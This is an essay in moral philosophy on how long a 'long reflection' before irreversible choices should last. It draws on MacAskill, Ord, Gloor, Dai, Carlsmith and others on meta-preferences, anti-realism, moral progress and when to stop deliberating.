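# How long a period of moral reflection do people's present wishes support?

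## Why the length of reflection depends on what people want

A woman who is deciding whether to have a child may want to think harder about her values first, because she cannot undo the choice. Her wish is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about her own preferences or about how she comes to have them. It is hard to say how much reflection would satisfy it. A month of talking to parents might be enough, or she might need a year. She might also find that each answer raises another question, and keep reflecting until she is too old to have a child.

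Some philosophers have proposed that humanity do something similar before it commits itself to a future. William MacAskill calls this the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe, postpones irreversible choices and works out what it values. In a 2018 interview, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he compared it to a person thinking about her values before she commits to a career, and said a civilisation could do the same before it spreads to the stars. Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*, a reference entry written for the effective altruism movement.

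The proposal addresses the danger of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. The companion entry *Value lock-in* uses a similar definition. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-run future, MacAskill favours a looser definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On this definition, powerful actors could end up with any of a wide range of values before the event, but afterwards they hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. Lock-in therefore comes in degrees, and it covers rulers who could change their minds but never will. MacAskill's example is a Stalin who, in the 1950s, uploads his mind to a computer, lives indefinitely and staffs the army and police with copies of himself. Less dramatic routes include a constitution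 that artificial intelligence enforces forever, and parents who can choose what their children will want.

### Where reflection ends, with and without a moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. Lukas Gloor, who argues against realism in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, grants that realists have an "obvious" time to settle their views, which is when they know enough to see the correct answers. Realists may have trouble recognising that moment, and they may judge that a slow search isn't worth continuing. But on their view, how long reflection takes to succeed depends on how hard the truth is to find, not on how long anyone would like to spend looking.

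Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral truths hold independently of what people value or would value. Reflection can still be worthwhile if this view is correct. The woman could learn that she was wrong about what raising a child involves, that two things she cares about conflict, or that the wish for a child was mostly her mother's. Many anti-realists call what she is looking for her idealised values, meaning the values she would hold after thinking under very good conditions. If every person had exactly one set of these to discover, reflection would have an endpoint under anti-realism too, though each person would have their own.

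Gloor thinks this is at most partly right, because some people's values are under-defined. Nothing about the person determines a unique set of values, so equally good reflections could reach different conclusions. He compares this to athletic fitness. Someone who sets out to become ideally fit discovers that marathon runners and sprinters have different bodies, and she can't work out which to train for by studying the word "fit" further. "Doing good" may be under-defined in the same way. Richard Ngo distinguishes realists from anti-realists similarly in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). As values change to fit a better understanding of the world, realists expect few possible outcomes or only one, while anti-realists expect many.

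When a person's values are under-defined, it is hard to derive a length of reflection from the ideal itself. To give "very good conditions" some content, Gloor imagines a retreat, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and virtual worlds in which copies of the visitor can live other lives and report back. The visitor decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop, so the duration depends on her own judgement about how to reflect. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill make a more general argument against a single correct procedure in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A person who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of idealising herself, or to follow a procedure she doesn't endorse over one she prefers. Duration is similar to the choices they list as left open by such a procedure,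 which include how much weight to give first intuitions and how far from her starting preferences a person will let the process take her.

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealisation produces too many ideal selves to give one answer about what the actual person should do. Varying the length of reflection adds more of them. The woman's self after ten years of reflection and her self after ten thousand would both be better informed than she is now, but they may disagree. On an anti-realist view, nothing outside her makes one a better guide than the other. She can't just decide to reflect until she reaches her idealised values, because which values she reaches may depend on how long she reflects.

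*Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes passages from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, in which he says that the long reflection aims for a final answer about the best kind of future. That may be the true answer, if truth applies to moral questions. If it doesn't, the aim is the answer on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection or, if they would not converge, the best conciliation between the remaining views. An anti-realist has to start from convergence and fall back on conciliation, and neither determines how long reflection should last. Convergence may never happen, and conciliation is a bargain that people can strike in year ten as well as in year ten thousand. An anti-realist can therefore base the length only on what people want, including what they want for their own future values.

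Many people are unsure which camp is right. Anyone who thinks realism might be true has an extra reason to keep reflecting, in case there is a moral truth to find. Gloor thinks this reason is only as strong as the chance that person gives realism, and that it has most force for people who have not yet formed convictions, his word for opinions that a person has decided to protect from further change.

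### What it means for wishes to support a length

People's present wishes support another year of reflection if, by those wishes, the year is worth what people give up for it. Gloor applies a similar test to the thinking a person can do now, asking whether time spent clarifying one's values yields information worth more than what one gives up by not acting on one's current, less certain view.

The test is whether people's present wishes support another year of reflection, and then the year after that. More thought would nearly always be of some use, so its usefulness alone doesn't settle how long reflection should last. A woman of twenty-nine and a woman of forty-one can wish equally sincerely and strongly to think harder about having a child, but that wish may support five more years of thought for the younger woman and only five more weeks for the older. We would therefore learn little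 about how much moral reflection people favour from a survey that found everybody in favour of it.

Present wishes also determine what counts for and against longer reflection. If the woman would come to love contemplation after thirty years of it, that counts in its favour now only if she already wants to become such a person or already trusts her later self to decide. Many people do want to leave some decisions to a wiser version of themselves. That is also a present wish, and some people have it strongly, others weakly or not at all.

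When we replace the woman with humanity, we also have to decide whose wishes count. *Reading List Preview* asks who Ord's "we" is, and raises the concern that the people who turn up for a long debate about values will be the reflective ones, who may come to think everyone else disagrees only because they haven't reflected enough. If the length of reflection depends on what people want, it also depends on the wishes of people with little interest in philosophy.

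"Wanting to reflect" can stand for at least four different wishes, and they point to different lengths.

The wish to get a decision right lasts as long as further thought has a fair chance of improving the decision. That could be an afternoon or several centuries, depending on how hard the question is and how much is at stake. The wish ends once the woman is confident that nothing she could learn would change her answer.

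The wish to keep growing has no end point. Someone who wants to go on becoming wiser or kinder gets what she wants by doing it, and would be sorry to finish. But this wish is a poor argument for delay, because she can grow while she acts. Bringing up a child might teach her more than another ten years of considering whether to do it.

Some people also want to be finished with deciding. Gloor suggests that a need for closure is one reason why some people settle their moral views sooner than others. He also lists impulsively locking in some set of values "to be done with it" as one way an elaborate reflection could go wrong. Doing so on impulse is plainly a mistake, but for an anti-realist, a steady, considered wish to close the matter is not an error, and it should count alongside a person's other wishes.

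Finally, people want things that delay would keep from them. For the woman, these are the child and the years she would have had with it. A society may have much more to lose. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill asks whether to speed up artificial intelligence, to cure disease and bring abundance as soon as possible, or to slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Philosophers' thought experiments tend to obscure this wish. In Gloor's retreat, the outside world is on pause, so nobody falls ill while the visitor thinks, and the visitor loses almost nothing by reflecting. Gloor notes that the lack of urgency could change which values the visitor ends up with. The pause also makes a long stay seem to require much less sacrifice than it would in the real world.

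One person can have all four wishes at once, and most people probably do to some degree. The improvement that further thought would bring to a decision and the losses from each year of delay are partly matters of fact, but how much they matter compared with the pleasure of growing and the relief of being done is not a factual question.

### Thinking time, calendar time and waiting

The length of a period of reflection can be measured in calendar time, the years that pass in the world, or in thinking time, the amount of deliberation that gets done. In 2018, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people working on questions of value for 10,000 years, which comes to a hundred trillion person-years of thought. In principle, the same amount of thinking could be done in far fewer calendar years. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that with advanced AI each person could run billions of reflection processes,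 each simulating what that person would think after millions of years.

So a person who wants a vast amount of thought need not want a vast delay, because the benefits of deliberation depend mostly on how much thinking is done, while the harms of delay depend mostly on how much time passes. But some experiences that inform reflection can't be sped up, such as watching a friend's child grow up. And if simulated versions of a person reach a conclusion after a million years, they still have to persuade her, in the time she has and with the mind she has. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Unless the person already wanted to defer to her simulated selves, she may well be unconvinced.

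Waiting also differs from keeping values open to revision. During a waiting period, people postpone some irreversible actions so that they can deliberate first. Keeping values open requires only that nobody make later change impossible. A country that can amend its constitution keeps its values open in this sense while it continues to build railways. The woman would be waiting if she put off having a child, but she could also keep her values open without waiting, by having the child and staying willing to rethink how she lives.

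Writers have moved some way towards the weaker demand. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His provisional list of its features includes preserving options and cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect, and neither requires banning all irreversible acts until a set date. A strict waiting period may not be possible. The *Long reflection* entry reports the criticism, from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, that making humanity safe enough to reflect at leisure would itself take large irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to put off. Any real waiting period would prohibit some irreversible acts and allow others.

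A period of reflection would also need a purpose. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, asks of proposals to pause AI, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" Wei Dai has a related complaint that the idea of a long reflection seems to him to imply that humans merely haven't had enough time to think. He believes the problem is that humans are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status, and that correcting this will take a long process that may fail. Someone who wants enough time to think and someone who wants to become fit to decide could therefore begin the same waiting period but disagree about when it should end.

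There are three main positions on how long the reflection should last. The first is that people's present wishes justify postponing irreversible choices for thousands of years or more. The second is that years or decades of deliberation would satisfy those wishes. The third is that people want to keep growing for as long as they live, with no waiting period.

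## The case for thousands of years or more

MacAskill gave his figure of 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history, on a January 2018 podcast by 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good. That September, he spoke of "a million years or something" on a podcast about aligning artificial intelligence with human values. MichaelA collected both passages.

Other writers drew on these interviews. In 2019, Hilary Greaves and colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the institute's research agenda, and cited MacAskill. They asked whether humanity's situation would warrant such a period, but did not recommend one. In February of that year, Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, mentioned "thousands or millions of years", which he thought he had got from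 MacAskill. He himself thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years, and said that this was not very different, strategically, from thousands or millions. That may be true for someone deciding whether to build powerful AI soon, but the difference would be large for the people who have to wait, since their grandchildren could live to see the end of a reflection that lasted a century.

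Ord was more cautious in *The Precipice* (2020). In a note to chapter 7, which *Reading List Preview* quotes, he guessed that it would be worth reflecting for "centuries (or more)" before making major irreversible changes. He compared the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for several centuries. He thought humanity could take even longer to decide about settling other galaxies, since reaching them would take millions of years.

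Ord now gives longer periods. In comments under Dai's July 2026 essay, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that the process would ideally take thousands of years. He set an upper bound of millions of years because he has calculated that humanity would start to lose appreciable fractions of its future beyond that point. He also clarified that he had always imagined the long reflection coming before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he thinks MacAskill had too. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to critics such as Robin Hanson, that the reflection would ban all new technology. In his view, humanity would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and could take each one after finding that the risk was low or unavoidable, or after working out a safer version.

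Only Ord's upper bound comes from a calculation. The other figures are guesses, most of which go back to two philosophers, and the largest is thousands of times the smallest. Whether people's present wishes support such long periods depends on the arguments for these figures.

### What past moral mistakes suggest

MacAskill first argues that intelligent people who were serious about ethics have been badly wrong. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that we probably hold some views that later generations will find just as abominable. Anyone who accepts this has reason to learn more about ethics and to avoid fixing current views in place in the meantime.

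The argument so far supports reflection of any length. The case for thousands of years also requires that people discover their moral mistakes slowly, as they have in the past. Aristotle defended slavery more than two thousand years before it was abolished in the Americas. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an extract from *The Precipice*, observes that moral improvement is hard to see from year to year but clear over centuries. He adds that people recognized the plight of animals only very recently, after industry had severely harmed them. People who reflected for ten years in 1700 would probably have missed most of what people now regard as the moral discoveries of the last three centuries.

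But the speed of past moral progress is a poor guide to how fast people could go if they tried. Ord himself points out that for much of the last three thousand years, few people were free to think about moral questions, and those few were cut off from one another. If billions of people worked on these questions together, they might make as much progress in a decade as people used to make in centuries.

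It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from thinking. In the *Politics*, Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Insofar as his defence of slavery depended on the technology of his day, better machines could undermine it without any ethical progress. A commenter under Dai's essay argues that machines have made it easier to behave well, that cameras have made it more rewarding to be seen doing so, and that our treatment of animals shows how little people themselves have changed. If that is right, a society that reflected for a thousand years while holding back its most powerful technologies might learn much less than the historical record suggests.

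Secular ethics is young, which is another reason to expect moral reflection to be slow. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that religious belief had long prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that open disbelief had become common only recently. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the study of "the positive", roughly what would make a future good, is at a much earlier stage than the study of what would make it bad. But young subjects can move quickly, as physics did in the century after Newton, so the youth of ethics is a good reason to expect large changes of view and a weaker reason to expect them to take millennia.

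The argument for a very long wait is that some acts would make moral mistakes permanent, whereas people or their descendants can usually change course. If settlers leave for other galaxies with a particular set of values, people on Earth who later change their minds may never be able to catch up with them. A commenter under Dai's essay contrasts two mistakes. A student trains for ten years as a doctor because her parents would be proud of her, then discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. Somebody else, who values happiness above everything, sends out self-replicating probes that convert the universe into matter designed for pleasure. That person's own body is converted too, so nobody is left to regret the mistake.

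How much waiting this justifies depends on what humanity is about to do. In a passage of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord says that before each step that could fix a large part of the future, humanity needs to be confident enough about the broad shape of its aims, though it need not have finished reflecting. By this rule, a base on Mars that people could later abandon would need little reflection, while an expedition to another galaxy might need a great deal.

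### A tiny share of the future

MacAskill's best-known argument for thousands of years of reflection is that humanity may last for billions of years, so "a mere 10,000 is actually absolutely nothing". When he compared this reflection to choosing a career, his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, proposed that a person should reflect for at least a few minutes, or 0.1% of the whole time. MacAskill agreed about the few minutes and said that the equivalent for a civilisation was tens of thousands of years.

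Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give several figures for how long humanity might have left. It has over 200,000 years if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. The Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will go on forming for trillions. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years, and the same share of an 80-year life is about seven hours. The other combinations come out very differently:

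| If humanity's future lasts | 10,000 years of reflection is like | 1 million years of reflection is like |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 4 years of an 80-year life | more than the whole life |
| 1 billion years | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 trillion years | 25 seconds | 42 minutes |

The 200,000-year future is the least relevant one, because under the proposal humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe before it starts to reflect, and a safe species should outlast the typical mammal. Even if we assume a billion-year future, the length that the analogy supports depends on how long we think a person should reflect before choosing a career. Wiblin's 0.1% gives a million years, the figure that MacAskill gave later in 2018. His "few minutes" gives about 120 years, if we take it to mean five minutes of an 80-year life.

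The comparison also leaves out who does the waiting. Ten thousand years is 125 consecutive lives of 80 years. A woman who spends seven hours thinking about her career gives up her own time and has the career afterwards. If she agrees to a reflection of 10,000 years, she will be dead for more than 99% of it, and even her great-grandchildren won't see the end. The proportion should persuade her only if she identifies with humanity's whole existence roughly as she does with her own life. Some people do, but others care mostly about the people now living, or about a particular place or tradition, and for them a billion years is the wrong total to divide by.

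In the September interview, MacAskill gave a reason for using that total. He thinks it at least plausible that morality has an aggregative component, meaning that value adds up across lives, so a vast future could contain a vast amount of value. An anti-realist can also care about the future in this way, but she can't say that someone who doesn't is mistaken.

For those who do add up value like this, the argument is powerful, because even a slim chance of a modest improvement can outweigh thousands of years of delay. Suppose waiting loses only the time itself, leaving aside the galaxies that drift out of reach meanwhile. If 10,000 years of reflection had one chance in a thousand of making a billion-year future 10% better, the expected gain would be 0.01% of the future's value, ten times the 0.001% lost by waiting.

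The people in those 125 lifetimes would not have to live badly either. Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue, and MacAskill imagined that humanity might have dealt with poverty and other severe problems before the reflection began. People would, however, miss whatever benefits the postponed steps would have brought them. Because Ord would postpone superintelligence and have people develop "narrower and safer tools" instead, these benefits include any cure that a superintelligence could find and those tools could not.

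### Being willing to wait and expecting to wait

A proposal that the long reflection last thousands of years can mean either that reflection would be worth that much time if it takes that long, or that it will take that long. Similarly, a woman might be willing to put off having a child for up to five years if it took her that long to be sure, and still expect to know by the spring.

Will Aldred, who compiled *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), reads MacAskill and Ord as making the first claim. Their wording mostly supports him. Ord wrote of what "would be worth spending", and MacAskill wanted humanity to be able to take as long as it needed. Dai's hundred years is a forecast, as is the view of Michael Aird (who posts as MichaelA) that humanity should, or at least will, spend less than 10,000 years. Ord's 2026 comments are closer to a forecast than his book was. He argues that moral improvement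 has come from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society over thousands of years, and that if people remove the traps they could get stuck in and "give the process long enough, we should get there".

The claim about how much time would be worth spending is easier to defend. It requires high enough stakes but doesn't depend on how fast anyone can think. It also doesn't require people to want a long reflection. Someone can accept a limit of ten thousand years while hoping that humanity finishes in fifty, and she would have no reason to regret it if AI helped people finish sooner.

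But nobody can apply "as long as it takes" without knowing what the time is for, and an anti-realist can't say it is for finding the moral truth.

### If there is no truth to find

The argument from past mistakes is harder to make if there is no moral truth. Aristotle may have got some facts wrong about slaves and about what an economy needs, but his values would not be false, only different from ours. People in the year 5000 will presumably also hold values different from ours, and it isn't obvious why we should want to wait for those values.

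In *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers whether they regard particular changes in society as progress. He does not claim that today's society is morally better overall than past ones. If readers do regard some changes as progress, then the word means something to them other than the passage of time, and they can hope for more progress.

A critic can reply that this is circular, because every society looks good by its own standards. That seems right about some changes and wrong about others. A slaveholder who hates cruelty but believes that his slaves suffer very little would have reason, by his own standards, to free them if he learned the truth. But he would have no reason to look forward to his great-grandchildren dropping one of his deepest beliefs only because it had gone out of fashion. People today can expect waiting to improve their values,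 by their own standards, only to the extent that future changes resemble the slaveholder's discovery. Some past changes surely did, but nobody has shown that most of them did, or that such changes would continue at the same rate for thousands of years.

A commenter under Dai's essay argues that even anti-realists should worry about stopping too soon, and compares reflection to factorising an enormous number. After a century of computing, a person has found only the factors 2 and 7, but then a hint shows her that her answer is incomplete. Another participant replied that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, whereas on this kind of anti-realism the outcome of a person's reflection is itself the goal. The analogy still shows that she could miss information she would have wanted, but not that a long enough search would give her a complete answer.

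Long reflection could also make things worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that our moral beliefs are probably better than the ones we would have if history ran again, and that we could have lost gains such as abolition, feminism and democracy. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a thousand more years might then move humanity back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on culture and people's beliefs. A realist can hope that the truth is one of them. An anti-realist has to rely on others, such as people's wish to be consistent and the lessons they draw from history. These forces don't always push towards things that people now value, and a longer period gives beliefs more time to drift.

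In comments from June 2020 under Gloor (2020), *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)*, Aird and Gloor discussed how much of the case for reflection survives. In the dialogue, a realist named Bob has built a superintelligent AI and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. The AI answers that this request doesn't single out anything definite, and that some judgement calls will remain however much anyone learns. Bob wonders whether he should have delayed the launch longer. More time would not have helped, because Bob wants to avoid making judgement calls at all. He also admits that he got out of the habit of forming definite moral opinions, since he knew he could soon consult something wiser. A society that had put off its largest decisions for a thousand years could lose that habit too.

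Aird pointed out that nobody has seen what people who knew everything would agree about, so the AI's confidence on this point goes beyond the evidence. Gloor accepted that he had made the AI very sure of itself to sharpen the dialogue. Aird himself thought realism was very likely false, but he largely acted as though it were true because he thought far more would be at stake if it were. He suggested that humanity keep its options open and improve its ability to reflect. After a few decades or centuries, people might have discovered that realism is true, or at least worked out what they were looking for. If not, they could act as anti-realists and would have spent "only" that much time badly.

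Gloor replied that anti-realists can support the same policy, because there are strong arguments for reflection even if realism is certainly false. He considered these arguments "less of a forced move", however, and saw considerations on the other side. Aird agreed that these arguments might not work for everyone. He wrote that people who give realism some weight should almost certainly value a long reflection if they are unsure what is right and care about the further future. He thought confident anti-realists should value it if their values favour it, "which maybe most but not all people's values do".

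The "maybe" reflects a question about people's psychology that neither of them tried to settle. Aird was sympathetic to the idea of a long reflection and wanted more people to favour it, but he said he might end it after a few centuries, even though a few more millennia would make humanity slightly more certain about what to do. He wanted to give some weight to moral views on which the nearer future matters most, and to avoid wasting resources in space. If even a supporter might stop then, people less interested in philosophy may well want to stop sooner.

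### Correcting people as well as giving them time

Dai thinks more thinking time won't cure some human flaws, including misplaced confidence. His examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he believes people tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. He also thinks that morality in practice is a kind of status game that discourages careful thought in most places, and that we don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it. He listed only flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence.

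If Dai is right, thinking time is a poor substitute for calendar time. A simulated person who is overconfident and easily led could reflect for ten thousand years in an afternoon and end up further from anything she would now endorse. Dai is hopeful because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long period. He wants to preserve the environment in which this happens and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. One commenter suggests that the progress comes from ideas spreading gradually among people who have different blind spots and can point out one another's errors. If so, the speed of progress depends on how quickly people persuade each other, and faster thinking by any one of them would help only a little.

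This is a better reason for a long wait than the number of unanswered questions, but it makes the length of the wait very hard to estimate. Dai finds the past progress mysterious, so he can't say how much longer it needs to continue.

Ord sees Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same project, though he isn't fully convinced by Dai's diagnosis and is unsure what it would mean for humans to be "bad at philosophy". They disagree more clearly about what should come first. Ord would have humanity deal with current dangers and build good defences against new ones before it starts reflecting. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people could steer the process into a state it can't leave, or end it early out of collective overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also wary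 of giving the process a formal structure, because that could make it easier to get stuck. If Dai is right, the first centuries of a long reflection would be the most dangerous, because people would be relying on the judgement they had set out to improve.

For an anti-realist, Dai's argument also depends on whether people see these traits as flaws. Hardly anyone wants to get their values from a skilled manipulator, and most people would probably prefer to know when they are overconfident. But a commenter under Dai's essay defends the desire for status as one of the main things that motivate people to do anything at all, and warns against trying to remove it. People who agree have no wish to spend a thousand years getting rid of it. The flaws that most people want to lose may not be the ones that take thousands of years to correct.

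## The case that years or decades would be enough

It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that humanity should reflect for years or decades and then stop. The shortest period that *Long reflection* quotes is Ord's "centuries (or more)". The closest thing to a defence of a shorter period is in *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post supporting Ord's idea. It suggests that people might get further in a few years of reflection with AI's help than they could in 1,000 years without it. But this would shorten only the calendar time. Anyone who thinks that years or decades would satisfy people's wishes has to hold that at some point people will have thought enough, even if further thinking took little time or effort.

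The case that years or decades would be enough has to draw on writers who don't all hold that view. Most of them discuss how one person should settle her values, and they give reasons to stop reflecting, not a number of years. Objections to very long periods don't show that a short one is enough. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could keep reflecting for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment, but even if he is right, ten years could be too short.

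### Why someone has to decide to stop

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor starts with the choices a person must make before she can reflect. If the visitor to his imagined retreat reflects alone, years of loneliness could distort her conclusions, but if she brings friends, she may drift towards their values. If she wants her mind enhanced, she must first decide whether she would trust the person she became. The order in which she hears the arguments may affect which ones she accepts, and even an adviser built to be neutral must choose how to present things.

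Gloor calls these decisions judgement calls. He asks why a person who is qualified to make them before she reflects isn't also qualified to form some moral convictions that early. She has faced questions about helping other people all her life, but nobody has practice at designing a series of simulated lives to learn from, so she could reasonably trust her view that cruelty is wrong more than her plan for testing that view.

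He places ways of reflecting on a spectrum from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reflector keeps her existing moral convictions and her way of reasoning about morality. At the extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and gains nothing from reflection. An open-minded reflector puts off forming convictions while she tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and the most open-minded leaves every question to be answered through reflection.

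Fully open-minded reflection may never finish. The visitor can always read another philosopher or try another simulated life, and without convictions, she has no basis for saying she has seen enough. To reach a conclusion, she must become more conservative over time. Gloor thinks an anti-realist may wait in vain for the right answer to become clear, because more information doesn't change what it is like to consider what to value. In the hundredth year, she may feel just as unsure that she is reflecting the right way. If she wants definite values, she has to commit to something, and no moral fact determines when she should do it.

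Gloor rejects both extremes for nearly everyone, and he thinks no point between them is best for everyone. He takes the dangers of long reflection seriously. A visitor who asks for a simulation to learn about pleasure might spend centuries in it and forget her other ideals, or she might meet an argument that persuades people only because it exploits a quirk of the human mind. But he thinks a person who doesn't yet understand her options should stay open-minded.

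Some moral questions can be answered sooner than others. In the comments, Dai told Gloor that he was reluctant to form any moral convictions while so confused about matters such as consciousness, and would rather wait for technology that could make him more intelligent. Gloor agreed that consciousness was a good topic to leave for later. But he thought people could decide much sooner how far to live for others, because that question is urgent and most of what they need to answer it is already available. For example, they can read Peter Singer's argument that the rich should give far more to the poor, or get to know someone who is living in hardship.

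Gloor's argument most directly supports a period of years or decades for someone who wants her considered values to guide her own life, because she has only a few decades in which to form them. That may be plenty for questions on which the main arguments and experiences are already available. Gloor doesn't show that ten years are enough for any particular question, but if he is right, stopping isn't a mistake merely because a person could have reflected for longer.

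### Ideal selves who never finish

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of him would value, which had been roughly his own best guess. To apply it, he needs an idealisation process good enough to settle what he should value. He considers having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, taking a step of reasoning only if ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. But he could equally ask for a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking, and choosing among these feels to him like a game of naming the largest number.

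On the view Carlsmith is examining, the outcome of the process is supposed to define what is valuable for him, so there is no separate truth for the copies to approach. A realist, by contrast, could say that more checking is worthwhile as long as it brings them closer to the truth. Anyone who rejects a ten-year reflection because a thousand-year reflection might overturn it faces the same difficulty, since a million-year reflection might overturn the thousand-year one too.

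An ideal self may also become too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who could choose a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith would want the lights if he became the being, but he still has to decide whether becoming it would be an improvement. When he imagines a civilisation of his copies exploring what to value, he is strongly inclined to defer to them early on, but less confident as they become harder to understand. If most people would react this way, their present wishes support the early stages of reflection more than the later ones.

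Carlsmith concludes that people have to "actively create" themselves, "often in the here and now". If a woman who already has all the information there is asks only what her fully informed self would choose, she won't get an answer, because she is that self and hasn't chosen yet.

It doesn't follow that she should choose soon. Carlsmith allows people to treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and defer to them as much as they like. A woman who decides to adopt whatever she would believe after a million years is also choosing who to be. Gloor describes such a person as trusting the procedure more than her own moral intuitions, and he accepts that some people do. Both writers weaken the claim that everyone must wait for an ideal self's verdict, but they leave each person free to want to wait.

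### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

Suppose the woman deciding whether to have a child tries to work out how long to think about it. She would need to estimate how likely further thought is to change her mind, and how much better the new decision would be. These estimates also take thought, so she would have to decide how long to spend on them, and then how long to spend on that decision. At some point she has to stop without having deliberated about whether to stop. A commission on the proper length of the long reflection would face the same regress in setting its own deadline.

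Sommavilla (2020), in *Setting Limits to Practical Reflection*, argues that people usually have no reason to start on this regress. He is arguing against the ideal, which goes back to Socrates, of examining one's reasons thoroughly before acting on them. He sets out the steps of the argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (2019). Deliberating is an action, and like any other action it requires a reason. Suppose the woman has thought about her decision and found good reason to have a child. She can now act on that reason or deliberate again, perhaps by looking for values she overlooked or by asking what justifies the ones she relied on. She already has a reason to have the child, but unless something else has happened, she has no reason to deliberate again, so she should act.

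Sommavilla accepts that a woman who decides to have a child might have decided differently after a fuller examination. Her values as a whole may count against having a child, and she may never notice. He still thinks she can be justified in acting on her decision.

He describes two kinds of case in which a person is justified in deliberating further. Someone may challenge her conclusion, which gives her something new to consider. Or her reasons may be so evenly balanced that they favour neither choice. She should then investigate until one side is stronger, but not so much that she damages her ability to pursue her other interests.

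Sommavilla thinks the decision to have a child calls for a great deal of reflection, but less than Socrates would have asked. He thinks a woman making this decision should imagine the life she would have and see whether her values draw her towards it, but she doesn't have to justify those values. On his anti-realist view, a person's values are supported only by one another. If she doubted all of them at once, she would have nothing left to defend any of them with, and he thinks this would probably lead to nihilism or suffering.

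The argument is convincing for everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, but it is much weaker for irreversible ones, where even a small chance of being wrong can be a good reason to reconsider. Sommavilla overlooks this when he claims that the woman has no reason to deliberate again. His own exceptions also apply to humanity, since Ord and MacAskill have challenged it to show that its values are fit to shape the whole future. By his standard, people should consider the challenge until one course of action seems better, and then stop. But a society that reopened the matter for each of billions of possible challengers would never act. It would need a way to tell new objections from repeated ones, and a rule about who may reopen the discussion.

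### Good enough values

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little information and computing power to find the best option, so they satisfice, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. This lets them end a search without calculating the best time to stop. Someone selling a house, for example, can set a price and accept the first offer above it without estimating every offer that might come later. Simon added that people raise their standard when they find good options easily and lower it when they don't.

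The woman could satisfice too. She might stop deliberating once she has talked to several parents and several people without children, found no conflict between her wishes that she couldn't live with, and held the same view for a year. This would end the regress, provided she didn't deliberate endlessly about the standard. But unlike the seller of the house, who isn't trying to find out what money is worth to him, she has to set her standard using the values she is examining. If she understands them poorly, she may set it too low. An anti-realist can reply that everybody has to start from the values they have, but those starting points can still differ in how well informed they are.

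Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, thinks most people are satisficers, who are content once they have met their core needs and desires and don't try to make even their own lives as good as possible. He offers no data for this, and he wants humanity to reflect deeply before it decides what to do with the distant future. People can also be content with their lives without being content with the state of their values. A man who doesn't want a better job might still want humanity to think very carefully before it settles the galaxy. Psychologists can measure how strongly people want to be done with moral questions.

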